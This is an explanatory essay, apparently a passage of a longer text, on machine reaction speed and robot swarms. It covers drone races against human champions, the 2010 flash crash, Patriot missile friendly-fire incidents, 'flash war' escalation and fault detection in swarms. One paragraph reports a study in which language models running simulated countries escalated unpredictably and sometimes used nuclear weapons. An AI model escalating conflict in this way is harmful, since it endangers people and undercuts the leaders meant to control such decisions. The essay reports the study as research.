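Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it. The racing drone in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) had a latency of 40 milliseconds from sensor to command, while expert human pilots average 220 milliseconds. The difference matters most when something unexpected happens at high speed, and when fast machines respond to one another.

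### From noticing to judging

Sensing delay is the time a person or machine takes to register an event. A simple reaction includes both this delay and one fixed response, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Choosing between several responses takes longer, and judging what the event means takes longer still.

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults to click a mouse as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, of which about 18 came from the equipment. Woods and colleagues subtracted the time each person needed to start moving a finger, and estimated that detection alone took about 131 milliseconds. The youngest group averaged 218 milliseconds and the oldest 239, because older people noticed the target just as quickly but moved more slowly. Other large studies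 have reported averages as high as nearly 400 milliseconds, perhaps partly because computer equipment can add as much as 100.

People react a little faster to sounds than to things they see. In *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances*, healthy volunteers had a median reaction time of 209 milliseconds to a sound and 250 milliseconds to something they saw.

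In *On the Rate of Gain of Information* (1952), the psychologist William Hick had subjects press a different key for each of several lamps. Each doubling of the number of lamps added around 150 milliseconds to the response time, and with eight lamps a response took about half a second.

Some judgements take people much longer than others. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, cite research in which a chess grandmaster needed about 650 milliseconds just to realise that she was in checkmate. They estimate that in many activities a person needs at least about one second to notice such a cue and act on it. Deciding whether a blip on a radar screen is an enemy can take minutes.

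At 100 kilometres an hour, or 28 metres per second, these delays correspond to very different distances:

| Delay | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The racing drone responds | 40 ms | 1 m |
| A person detects a target on a screen | 130 ms | 4 m |
| A person makes a simple reaction | 250 ms | 7 m |
| A grandmaster recognises checkmate | 650 ms | 18 m |
| A person makes a quick judgement | 2 s | 56 m |

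Human pilots can still race at this speed because they anticipate. A pilot who has practised on a track starts turning before reaching the gate, so their reaction delay matters little until something unexpected happens.

Many swarms also react much more slowly than a racing drone. For example, a person could have reacted faster than the ball-shaped robots with simulated vision.

### Racing against human champions

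Kaufmann and colleagues' drone, Swift, raced three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates, where the pilots had practised for a week. Swift used a neural network that the team had trained in simulation by reinforcement learning. It won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one.

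Swift's short latency probably explains only part of its lead. It took off 120 milliseconds before the pilots on average, but it also flew tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift's training optimised longer stretches of the course, while pilots plan only about one gate ahead. Swift also measured its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. Its slower camera was a disadvantage, taking 30 images a second compared with 120 for the pilots' cameras.

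Swift lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two because it was slower. It had no information about the other drone, so it flew just as aggressively when it was well ahead, while a human pilot could slow down to avoid a crash. Human pilots could also carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, but Swift had not been trained to recover. Changes in lighting could also make it fail.

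*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Swift's designers had used motion capture to collect training data, but the organisers of this contest banned all outside tracking. The Delft drone had one camera and motion sensors. It reached 28.23 metres per second, and its best time for two laps of the 11-gate track was 16.56 seconds.

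The knockout races were a less complete test than the Delft drone's victory suggests, because none of the three champions recorded a finishing time against it. In the final, the drone didn't record one either. But it finished its earlier rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the human who won the race for third place took 19.14 seconds.

Other autonomous drones did much worse. Two were eliminated after recording no time in their first races against humans. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a drone that won podium places in several events at the championship, but its top speed in the main time trial was only 43.2 kilometres an hour.

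A human won the next contest, in January 2026. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Minchan Kim beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute five races to four. He often let it take an early lead and flew steadily until it crashed. In the deciding race, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. It had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

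A few weeks later, *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack* (Bunker and Bunker, 2026) called the 2025 victory an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war. The program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. The comparison seems premature, since human champions did not come back to win at Go the next year.

### Away from a known track

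Racing drones start with detailed information about the course. Swift located itself by comparing the gates it detected with a map of the track. Bahnam and colleagues describe software for the Delft drone that also used a map, along with the gates' known size and shape, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the drone had no preloaded map. The organisers had forbidden the teams only from measuring the track precisely. A drone over a forest or a town has no such gates, and the size of anything it meets may be unknown.

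Seeing far enough ahead is as important as reacting quickly. Suppose a drone flying at 28 metres per second detects a wall. If it can brake at about five times the acceleration of gravity, it needs roughly 8 metres to stop. Swift's latency would add about 1 metre, and an expert pilot's about 6. If the drone could see 10 metres ahead, it would barely stop in time with Swift's latency but would hit the wall with the pilot's. Both could stop easily if the drone could see 50 metres ahead, and neither could if it saw only 5. This leaves out the time the drone needs to tilt before it can brake, so the real margins would be smaller.

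Other drones are harder to deal with than walls because they move. The Delft drone could not detect them, and in a race between four autonomous drones it flew into one it was lapping. In another four-drone race at the 2026 championship, two drones clipped the gates almost at once and a third spiralled off course, so only one finished. Aaesha Al Shehhi of the Technology Innovation Institute said that a nearby drone can disturb the sensors enough to make another lose control. The organisers' press release on Business Wire praised the winner of the main multi-drone race for "strong multi-agent planning", but *On Your Own* (2025) listed the coordination of several autonomous racers as an open problem.

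### The flash crash

Financial markets have a much longer record of fast machines responding to one another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two American regulators investigated this "flash crash" and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Fears about European debt had already pushed the Dow Jones share index down 2.5% before the crash, the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported. At 2.32 p.m., a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

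Presumably somebody chose that rule because a busy market can usually absorb more sales. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought many of the contracts, then began selling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded about 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

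Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If the high-frequency firms double the volume by trading among themselves, the program sells 1,800, even though no one else wants to buy more. Those extra sales push the price down and give the firms more contracts to trade with each other, which raises the volume again. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) calls this a negative feedback loop, presumably because it did harm. Engineers would call it positive feedback, since each round makes the next one larger.

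Other traders were selling alongside the program. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' finding that long-term sellers sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. As prices fell, some high-frequency firms withdrew from the market, which left fewer buyers.

At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, more buyers came forward, and prices steadied when trading resumed. The pause worked even though the fund manager's program, which had fed the fall, kept selling until 2.51 as the market rose. It did not protect trading in the shares of individual companies, which went through a separate crisis from about 2.45.

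Slow human reflexes do not fully explain the crash, because the program ran for 13 minutes before the pause, long enough for someone at the fund to stop it. But someone watching only the program would have seen it following its instructions. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a review of human-machine systems, makes the general point that nobody can deduce the collective result from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone.

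### Price swings too quick for people

Johnson and colleagues looked for events too fast for human intervention. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the final version of their study, reports 18,520 swings in American share prices from 2006 to 2011 that each lasted less than 1.5 seconds. A swing counted only if the price moved at least ten times in one direction without reversing and changed by more than 0.8%.

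Price swings that lasted more than a second followed a regular statistical pattern, with larger ones becoming rarer at a steady rate. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included shorter swings. They inferred that in falls shorter than about 650 milliseconds and rises shorter than about 950 milliseconds, machines set the price without people.

They explained the price swings with a model in which traders choose strategies based on recent price movements. If each trader looks at the last m movements, the model has 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. Programs that must act very quickly have to be simple, so m is small. With m = 3 there are only 16 strategies, so 100 traders average about six per strategy. With m = 9 there are 1,024, so few traders share one. Traders who share a strategy buy or sell together without intending to. Quadrupling the number of traders makes price swings about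 four times as large when strategies are crowded, but only twice as large when they aren't. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson calls such a crowd a "cyber mob" and suggests that the model may also apply to cyber-warfare.

The model is a plausible warning about swarms whose members all run the same program, but the evidence for it in markets is weaker than the count of 18,520 suggests. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) examined 100 heavily traded shares and found 526 such swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 swings, 444 were in American Airlines shares on a single day, when traders who had bet on the price falling rushed to buy shares back. The largest price jumps tended to occur at low trading volumes, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices had usually widened beforehand.

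Henrichs and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a brief shortage of people and programs willing to trade, though they did not rule out other causes. During such a shortage, a single order from a human or a program can move the price a long way without a chain of machines reacting to one another. Neither Henrichs and colleagues nor Johnson and colleagues could see who had made each trade. Observers of a swarm face the same difficulty, as with the drones that circled over Velykyi Burluk.

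### Why machines in the air have no pause button

An exchange can pause a market because every order in that market passes through it. During the five seconds, nobody could trade E-Minis, and people and programs could reassess the price. The contracts didn't change hands during the pause, so waiting did little harm. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme share trades afterwards.

A decentralised swarm has no single point through which every action passes, and if its members have no radio, nobody can signal them to stop. When two opposing swarms meet, no exchange can pause them both, and neither side would want to pause alone. Physical actions are also harder to pause or undo, because a winged drone has to keep moving to stay up, a hovering one uses its battery, and an explosion is irreversible.

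Designers could instead give each machine its own version of the safeguard. For example, a search drone might slow down and move away from its neighbours whenever the spacing between them starts to change sharply. This could stop a local disturbance from spreading, but each drone would judge the disturbance from its own view, so half the group might pause while the other half flew into the disturbance.

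Even in a market, a five-second pause may be too short after major news. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an American advisory committee gave this warning, although it thought the pause had worked well. People would need longer to find out what had happened, whereas the programs needed only fresh prices.

### A veto with almost no time to use it

People were in charge of the American Patriot air-defence system in 2003, but they did not prevent two fatal mistakes. Its computer tracks objects by radar and classifies them as aircraft or missiles. Depending on the mode, the crew either has to approve a launch or can only stop one that the computer has ordered.

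On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. A British board of inquiry concluded in a 2004 report that the battery's computer had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

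A minute is 240 times as long as a simple reaction, so faster reflexes would not have helped. The crew lacked good evidence against the computer's classification. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, and the crew's training had not prepared them well for false alarms.

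On 2 April, another Patriot shot down an American Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former American soldier, writes that operators saw what seemed to be a ballistic missile and that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare for a decision. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

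The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that operators had learned to trust its software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions, while the Patriots had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Even if a computer mistook only one mission in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

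A person's veto is useful only if they can learn something the computer has not taken into account, and have time to do so. Both are harder when one person watches many machines.

### Could machines escalate a conflict before leaders step in?

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a military version of the flash crash. Suppose two countries patrol a disputed stretch of sea with autonomous drones that fire if they detect an attack. One drone mistakes a flare for a missile and shoots. The other side's drones fire back, and dozens of machines have fired before either government hears about the first shot.

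Whether the mistake spreads depends on how many shots each shot provokes. If each provokes an average of 1.5 in reply and a round takes ten seconds, the mistake leads to about 58 shots in the tenth round, 100 seconds later. If the average is 0.8, the exchange will probably die out. Slower rounds give people more time to intervene, although the growth per round stays the same. If a round took an hour because people had to approve each reply, leaders would have ten hours to telephone one another before the exchange reached the same size.

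Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, ran a wargame in which the United States, its allies and its opponents all had advanced autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to signal resolve, which suggests that leaders might remove human approval just when they most need it. This evidence is limited, because it comes from one exploratory game whose outcome depended on the scenario and on how the organisers thought such machines would behave.

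Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run simulated countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The simulation moved forward a day at a time, so the study concerns the quality of the models' judgement rather than their speed, and it is not evidence that a war could start in seconds.

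One reply to the flash-war argument is that people can set limits in advance. They might confine the drones to a small area, limit the number of shots or forbid them to pursue anyone. In the example, a limit of one shot per drone would prevent endless growth, as long as new drones did not keep arriving. How well this works depends on whether somebody has thought of the right limit. The fund manager's program was limited to 9% of trading volume, but a price limit would have been more useful. The Patriot's classification criteria were also limits set in advance, but the Tornado met them.

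Another reply is that reaction time accounts for very little of the delay in war. A drone that flies 10 kilometres to its target at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes. Cutting its response to an order from 250 milliseconds to 40 would save about a fifth of a second, or 0.06% of the journey time. Commanders also spend hours gathering information, moving forces and getting permission. This is a good argument against treating drone races as a preview of war. It is less reassuring about decisions, because a force that wanted to save minutes or hours would have to automate identification and permission, the stages where somebody might notice a mistake.

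Fast reactions can also prevent harm. An interceptor that has only a few seconds to reach a diving drone may save lives only if it does not wait for a person to approve the attack, and a government that trusts its defences has less reason to strike first. The Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft also protected troops and cities from missiles. A fast automatic defence is easiest to justify when it can attack only targets already heading for the people it protects, such as an interceptor that ignores anything flying away. That restriction would not have saved the Tornado, one of the two friendly aircraft, because the computer showed it as a missile flying towards the battery.

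## What happens when some members fail or are misled?

Engineers often call swarms robust because no member is essential. If drone 6 drops out of the search, the other nine can cover its part of the maize field. Winfield and Nembrini pointed out in *Safety in Numbers* (2006) that researchers claimed this robustness more often than they supported it with experiments or analysis.

The claim is most plausible when each robot could finish the job alone and extra robots only speed it up. *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) calls this parallel work and contrasts it with team work, in which the result comes from robots responding to one another. In team work, a faulty robot also changes what the healthy ones do.

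### Broken robots that hold the others back

Bjerknes and Winfield tested teamwork with ten small wheeled robots that had to travel together to an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it or another robot blocked it, but not the beacon's direction. The robots steered away from close neighbours, and turned back towards the group if they had gone 2.5 seconds without avoiding another robot. Robots in the light kept a slightly larger distance than those in shadow, so the ones in front edged away from the ones behind. This moved the whole group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute, but only if at least five robots were working.

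The team then made robots fail on purpose, with ten runs for each kind of failure. When one robot failed completely, the others took 387 seconds on average to leave it behind, compared with an estimated 328 if it had not slowed them. When only its motors failed, they took 879 seconds.

The difference comes from the infrared lamps the robots used to find one another. A dead robot's lamp goes out, so the others treat it as an obstacle and drive round it. A robot with broken motors keeps flashing, so its neighbours still count it as part of the group and turn back towards it whenever they start to move away. This is a partial failure, a fault that leaves a machine active but behaving wrongly. With two such robots, the group broke down in four runs out of ten. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

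Adding robots can make matters worse. In this swarm, a larger group is wider and also moves more slowly, so the time it needs to get clear of a broken robot grows in proportion to its size, by about 88 seconds per robot. Meanwhile, more robots means more breakdowns. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, a figure from a study of other robots, and that the group can cope if no more than a tenth of its members are broken. These assumptions give the following results:

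| Robots | Time to leave a broken robot behind | Average number of new failures in that time | Failures the group can bear | Chance of staying within that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 26 | 10 | Almost 0 |

Making each robot more reliable helps more than adding robots. If each ran for 24 hours on average before failing, a group of 70 would be about as reliable as the group of 20 in the table.

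The figures for larger groups are rough, because they extend results from ten robots and treat every failure as a motor failure, the worst kind. A swarm that did not slow down as it grew would also do better than these figures suggest. But the ten-robot trials alone show that a swarm is not automatically robust. In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Millard (2016) similarly concludes that adding robots cannot solve the problems that partly failed ones cause, and that a swarm has to deal with those problems actively.

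### One flaw in every machine

Spare machines are most useful when failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another no more likely. Suppose a task needs at least 90 of 100 machines, and each is 95% reliable. On average, five fail. The chance of losing more than ten is

1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.011

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = 10, and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k machines fail. The task therefore fails about 1% of the time.

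Now suppose a single flaw, present in every machine, causes all the failures. Each machine is still 95% reliable, and the average loss is still five. But 95% of the time no machine fails, and 5% of the time all 100 do. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw or event disables many members at once. Even if only a tenth of each machine's risk came from the shared flaw, the chance of losing all 100 to it would be 0.5%, and adding a thousand machines with the same flaw would not reduce that chance.

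A single cause can make many members of a swarm fail together, because they usually have the same parts, run the same program and fly in the same weather. In each of two well-documented drone shows, one cause affected many machines, although the shows were centrally scripted and so were not swarms in the narrow sense.

Wind caused 427 of 500 drones to end up in the harbour during a show in Melbourne on 14 July 2023, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*. The drones could fly safely in winds of up to 29 kilometres an hour. Before the launch, the crew measured winds of up to 26 kilometres an hour, but only at ground level, and the wind in the show area was more than twice the limit. The drones followed stored paths that brought them within about 1.5 metres of each other, and they had no sensors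 for avoiding collisions.

Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 were showing errors. About a minute later, more than half were. The pilot ordered the drones to hold position, but had not selected any to receive the order. A second order, sent five seconds later, reached every drone still connected, but within about a minute the control computer had lost contact with almost 400.

The drones' own safeguards added to the losses. A drone that crossed the boundary of the show area was supposed to turn back, and to shut off its motors if it stayed outside. This is reasonable for one stray drone, but the wind was pushing hundreds off course together. The control screen displayed the wind speed throughout, but the pilot did not know about the display, and the software had no alarm for excessive wind.

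Wrong data caused the drone show accident in Orlando on 21 December 2024. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had not sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), a local news report on the board's final findings, adds that someone had entered the centre of the show about 5 metres from its intended position. The software therefore gave drones the wrong paths, some of which crossed during take-off. A separate error of about 7 degrees in the show's heading brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

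The pilot of a drone show at Lake Eola in Orlando lost control of 43 drones, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). One hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show because he thought stopping them might create new dangers. The NTSB said the probable cause was his failure to centre the show over the launch site. The drones that collided need not have been faulty, since they could crash by following their instructions.

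Sensors and a separation rule might have prevented some of the Orlando collisions. They would have helped much less in Melbourne, where the drones were not powerful enough to hold their positions. Local rules can also contain a flaw that every machine shares. Testing before release may reveal the flaw, but only if the test reproduces the conditions that trigger it. The night before the Melbourne show, the crew tested ten drones in a hover at 10 metres, far below the show's planned height.

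Both operators have since required two approved pilots at every show, and the Orlando company has added independent checks of the settings. A swarm's designers could similarly use two kinds of sensor or two versions of the program, so that one flaw does not affect every machine. The versions would still need compatible behaviour, such as moving right when two machines meet head-on, as the four-legged robots did.

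### Finding a faulty neighbour by watching it

The robots in the beacon experiment would have lost less time if they had recognised the broken one and stopped turning back to it. Without messages, they would have had to spot it by sight, which is difficult while moving. To a robot driving forwards, a stationary neighbour seems to slide backwards, while one driving alongside at the same speed seems to stand still.

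Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, based a solution on young locusts, which march in bursts. Each of their simulated robots alternates between driving and stopping to watch its neighbours. During a stop, it flags as suspect any neighbour that stays still the whole time that neighbour is in view. When it moves again, it keeps clear of suspects that are too close and ignores those farther away, so a broken robot can no longer pull it back. With the timings the team chose, a robot spends roughly 30% of its time standing still.

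But healthy robots stop too, and two that pause at the same moment each classify the other as broken. When the robots always avoided suspects, the group split into pieces that moved in different directions. Halving the strength of their response to suspects did not work well either. The best method was for each robot to choose at random, at every time step, whether to treat each suspect as broken or healthy, with equal probability. This reduced the influence of broken robots while letting healthy suspects keep some of theirs.

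Shefi and colleagues simulated groups of 25, 40 and 60 robots, with none, 10% or 20% of them stuck in place, and ran each combination 50 times for 20 minutes. Without the pauses, the healthy robots' headings agreed less as the number of stuck robots increased, and the effect seemed stronger in larger groups. Groups that paused did at least as well in every combination, and their advantage grew with the number of faults. They were slower without faults, because some robots were always standing still, but they kept up their speed as faults increased. The method also helped when 8 of 40 robots moved at 30% of their normal speed, after the team adjusted the detection thresholds by hand.

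These results are good, but they cover only stuck and slow robots. A drone whose steering has jammed on one heading would pass the test because it moves at full speed, and its neighbours would still turn to follow it. The simulated cameras also recognised every robot in view and made no measurement errors, unlike the cameras on real robots described earlier. Pausing to look around is also harder in flight, because a winged drone cannot stop and a gust can move a hovering one while it watches.

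Some faults can be caught before they do harm, since a worn motor may slow down long before it stops. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that dealing with gradual faults early worked at least as well as reacting to failures in almost all the cases tested.

### What robots learn by comparing estimates

Robots that can exchange messages can also find faults by comparing their estimates of what the group is doing. In *SyncSBC*, Raveendra, Mattson and Brown (2026) at the University of Utah gave small wheeled robots a sensor that detects other robots in a single line of sight. A neural network on each robot uses its recent readings to estimate the whole group's behaviour, such as gathering, circling or spreading out. Each robot sends its estimate to others within range and rates how likely it is to be faulty itself, based on how much it disagrees with the rest. Raveendra and colleagues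 report that the method accurately identified the anomalies in tests on real robots, first with one that had halted and then with two whose controllers they had altered.

Comparing estimates can reveal faults that watching for stillness would miss, as the altered controllers show. A robot that circles while the others spread out is moving normally, so a neighbour that checked only its speed would not notice the fault.

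Without messages, each robot has only its own estimate. If its readings change, it cannot easily tell whether it has developed a fault, a neighbour has, or the whole group has changed its behaviour. It also cannot warn robots that are out of sight. The Utah method needs a network in which a message can reach every robot, directly or through others, and it works only if the robots report their actual estimates.

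### Robots that give false information

A Byzantine robot is a member that sends or displays false information, through a fault or by intent. The name comes from a 1982 puzzle by the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which Byzantine generals have to agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. If nobody can prove who wrote a message, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f traitors, so a group of 100 can tolerate up to 33. Three generals cannot reach agreement if one is a traitor. If the first tells a loyal general to attack and the second claims the first told him to retreat, the loyal general cannot tell which of them is lying.

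Suppose ten robots have to report how much of a tiled floor is white, and the true answer is 40%. If two of them report 100%, the average rises to 52%, and the group wrongly concludes that most of the floor is white.

Volker Strobel and his colleagues in Brussels have studied tasks of this kind with robots that record their reports in a blockchain, a shared ledger that every robot keeps a copy of and none can secretly rewrite. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo made robots pay digital tokens to take part. Useful reports earned tokens back, so robots that kept sending harmful ones ran out of tokens and lost their influence. They tested this with up to 24 real robots and more than 100 simulated ones.

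The method depends on how many members are honest. With two false reports in the example, the honest robots are 12 points from the average and the false ones are 48, so a rule that penalises reports far from the average penalises the false ones. With six false reports, the average is 76%. The honest robots are then 36 points away and the false ones only 24, so the same rule would penalise the honest ones. The ledger also can be trusted only while fewer than a third, or fewer than half, of the robots that write to it are dishonest, depending on its design.

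Rewarding agreement also suits some tasks better than others. Every robot can measure a tiled floor, but if drone 3 is the only one to have seen the child in the maize field, its correct report will disagree with the others. The group would have to send another drone to check before judging the report.

A ledger requires memory, computing power, time and, above all, messages. If the group splits into two parts that lose contact, each part may continue its own version of the ledger, and the robots have to reconcile the two when they meet again. Light could carry the messages instead of radio, but probably not fast enough. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long. At 10 bits per second, the rate of the infrared lamps described earlier, sending one signature would take 51 seconds, not counting the report it protects.

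### Why appearance is weak proof of identity

A digital signature shows that the sender holds a secret key. A robot's appearance contains no secret, because anyone can see the features its neighbours use to recognise it. Members of a swarm also usually look alike, so appearance tends to show what type of machine a robot is rather than which one.

This makes it hard to keep a record of a neighbour's behaviour. In the simulations by Shefi and colleagues, a robot that goes out of sight and reappears counts as a new neighbour, so a suspected robot can lose its record by passing behind another robot. Tokens and votes would not work here, because they require each member to keep one identity.

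A robot that identifies others by sight might mistake an outsider or an object for a member, or a real member might move in a way that misleads the others. These errors can occur without deliberate deception, as the false sightings by the outdoor drones and the wheeled robots showed. If V2Us recognise one another by their painted wings, as Bondar suspects, they may make similar mistakes. Neither of the two laboratory teams tested deliberate deception, so their results do not show how often it would succeed.

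One advantage of coordinating by sight instead of radio is that an impostor has to be physically present and directly affects only the robots that can see it. A single radio transmitter can pretend to be 50 robots unless the group controls who may join. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) addresses this problem with a ledger run by the members.

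When a drone averages its own heading with those of six neighbours, a false heading from one neighbour gets only a seventh of the weight at each step. But if that neighbour never changes its heading, it could still turn the group, like the fixed leader described earlier.

Designers can reduce the harm without solving the problem of identity by limiting what any neighbour can cause a machine to do. For example, a search drone could be programmed to stay inside a fixed area even if every drone around it appeared to be leaving. It would need a reliable way to find its own position, because otherwise it could follow its neighbours across the boundary without detecting the crossing.

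## Can a swarm's behaviour be predicted before it is released?

Engineers can often predict a swarm's average behaviour, and can sometimes prove that it will stay within certain limits, but they can rarely predict what each robot will do. Testing one robot thoroughly isn't enough to predict how the swarm will behave, because swarms show emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that isn't written into any single robot's rules. Emergent behaviour can be useful, as in flocking, but it can also be dangerous.

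Suppose robots fetch coats in a public cloakroom, and each one stops when something is in its way, which is a sensible rule for a robot working near people. If several of them meet in front of the fire exit, each may wait for the others to move, and together they block the way out. Testing the robots one at a time would not reveal this problem.

A group that behaved well in tests may behave differently when it is larger or more crowded. In the Vicsek model, for example, particles that move in random directions at low density start to move in the same direction when the density is high enough.

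### Does emergence depend on the observer?

Researchers disagree about whether emergence is a property of the swarm or depends on what an observer knows. Vega and Nowzari argue that it depends on the observer's knowledge, so two people watching the same machines can disagree about whether anything has emerged if only one of them knows how the machines work. They reject A. J. Ryan's view that only scope (how much of the system the observer can see) and resolution (in how much detail) matter. Other researchers leave the observer's knowledge out of the definition and hold that an emergent pattern would arise whether or not anyone understood it.

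Carlos Gershenson, who studies complex systems, has pointed out that if emergence were defined as surprise, it would measure our ignorance and would disappear once somebody explained the pattern. Vega and Nowzari largely agree, and conclude that anyone who classifies a system should state what knowledge they based the classification on.

The two sides seem partly to be talking about different things. By Vega and Nowzari's own definition, the kind of emergence found in flocks requires members that respond to one another. Whether they do is a fact about the machines, even if an observer doesn't know it. Surprise depends on the observer, but it is a poor guide to danger, since a blocked fire exit is just as dangerous if somebody expected it.

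Someone who has both watched a swarm and read its program can better predict how it will behave in new conditions than someone who has only watched it, so anyone who claims a swarm is safe should say what the claim is based on. Observers may also stop watching too soon. In one of Vega and Nowzari's simulations, the agents took about 100 seconds to settle into a circle, so a one-minute test would have ended before the circle formed.

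### Too many combinations to check

Someone who has read the robots' program still cannot check every situation. If each of 20 robots can be in one of ten states, such as searching, carrying or avoiding an obstacle, the group has 10²⁰ possible combinations of states. A computer checking a million of these per second would need about three million years.

The number falls sharply if the robots are interchangeable and only the count in each state matters. With two robots and three states, for example, there are nine joint states but only six sets of counts, because "A searches while B carries" and "B searches while A carries" become the same case. For 20 robots and ten states, the number of cases is

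C(20 + 10 − 1, 10 − 1) = C(29, 9) = 10,015,005

The same computer could check these in about ten seconds.

*Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) warns that this shortcut assumes all the robots behave alike. A robot with a broken motor would need extra states of its own. The counts also leave out where the robots are. "Six searching, four avoiding" could describe ten drones spread evenly over the maize field or crowded into one corner and about to collide. The counts do not record which drones can see each other either, and in a swarm that coordinates by sight, this largely determines what each drone does next.

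The problem returns when positions are included again. On an 8-by-8 grid with four possible headings, each robot has 256 combinations of position and heading, and twenty robots together have more than 10⁴⁸.

### Equations for the whole group

Mathematical models avoid this problem by describing the group without following its members. If each of 100 searching robots has a 10% chance of finding something in any minute, and stops searching when it does, about 90 will still be searching after one minute and 81 after two. Such averages are a better guide to large groups than to small ones. With ten robots, the model predicts one find in the first minute, but there is a 35% chance of none.

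Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, included position by treating the swarm as a density that varies from place to place, like ink in water. For robots doing a particular job, the density ρ (rho) changes over time as follows:

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(uρ) + ∇·(D∇ρ) + R

The first term on the right describes robots moving with velocity u, for example towards a target. The second describes them spreading from crowded places to emptier ones, at a rate set by D. The last term, R, describes robots changing jobs, such as from searching to returning home, which doesn't change the total number of robots.

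A neural network uses what each robot senses to adjust how the robots move, how they spread out and how often they change jobs. Jin and colleagues tried this in simulation and on small wheeled robots. The tasks were foraging, formation changes, and search and rescue, which they describe as proofs of concept.

The equations have no fixed group size, and they become an exact match for the movement of individual robots only as the group grows extremely large. A density of two robots per square metre does not show whether those two are about to collide. The model is therefore better at predicting where a crowd will form than at ruling out a collision.

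### Checking every case

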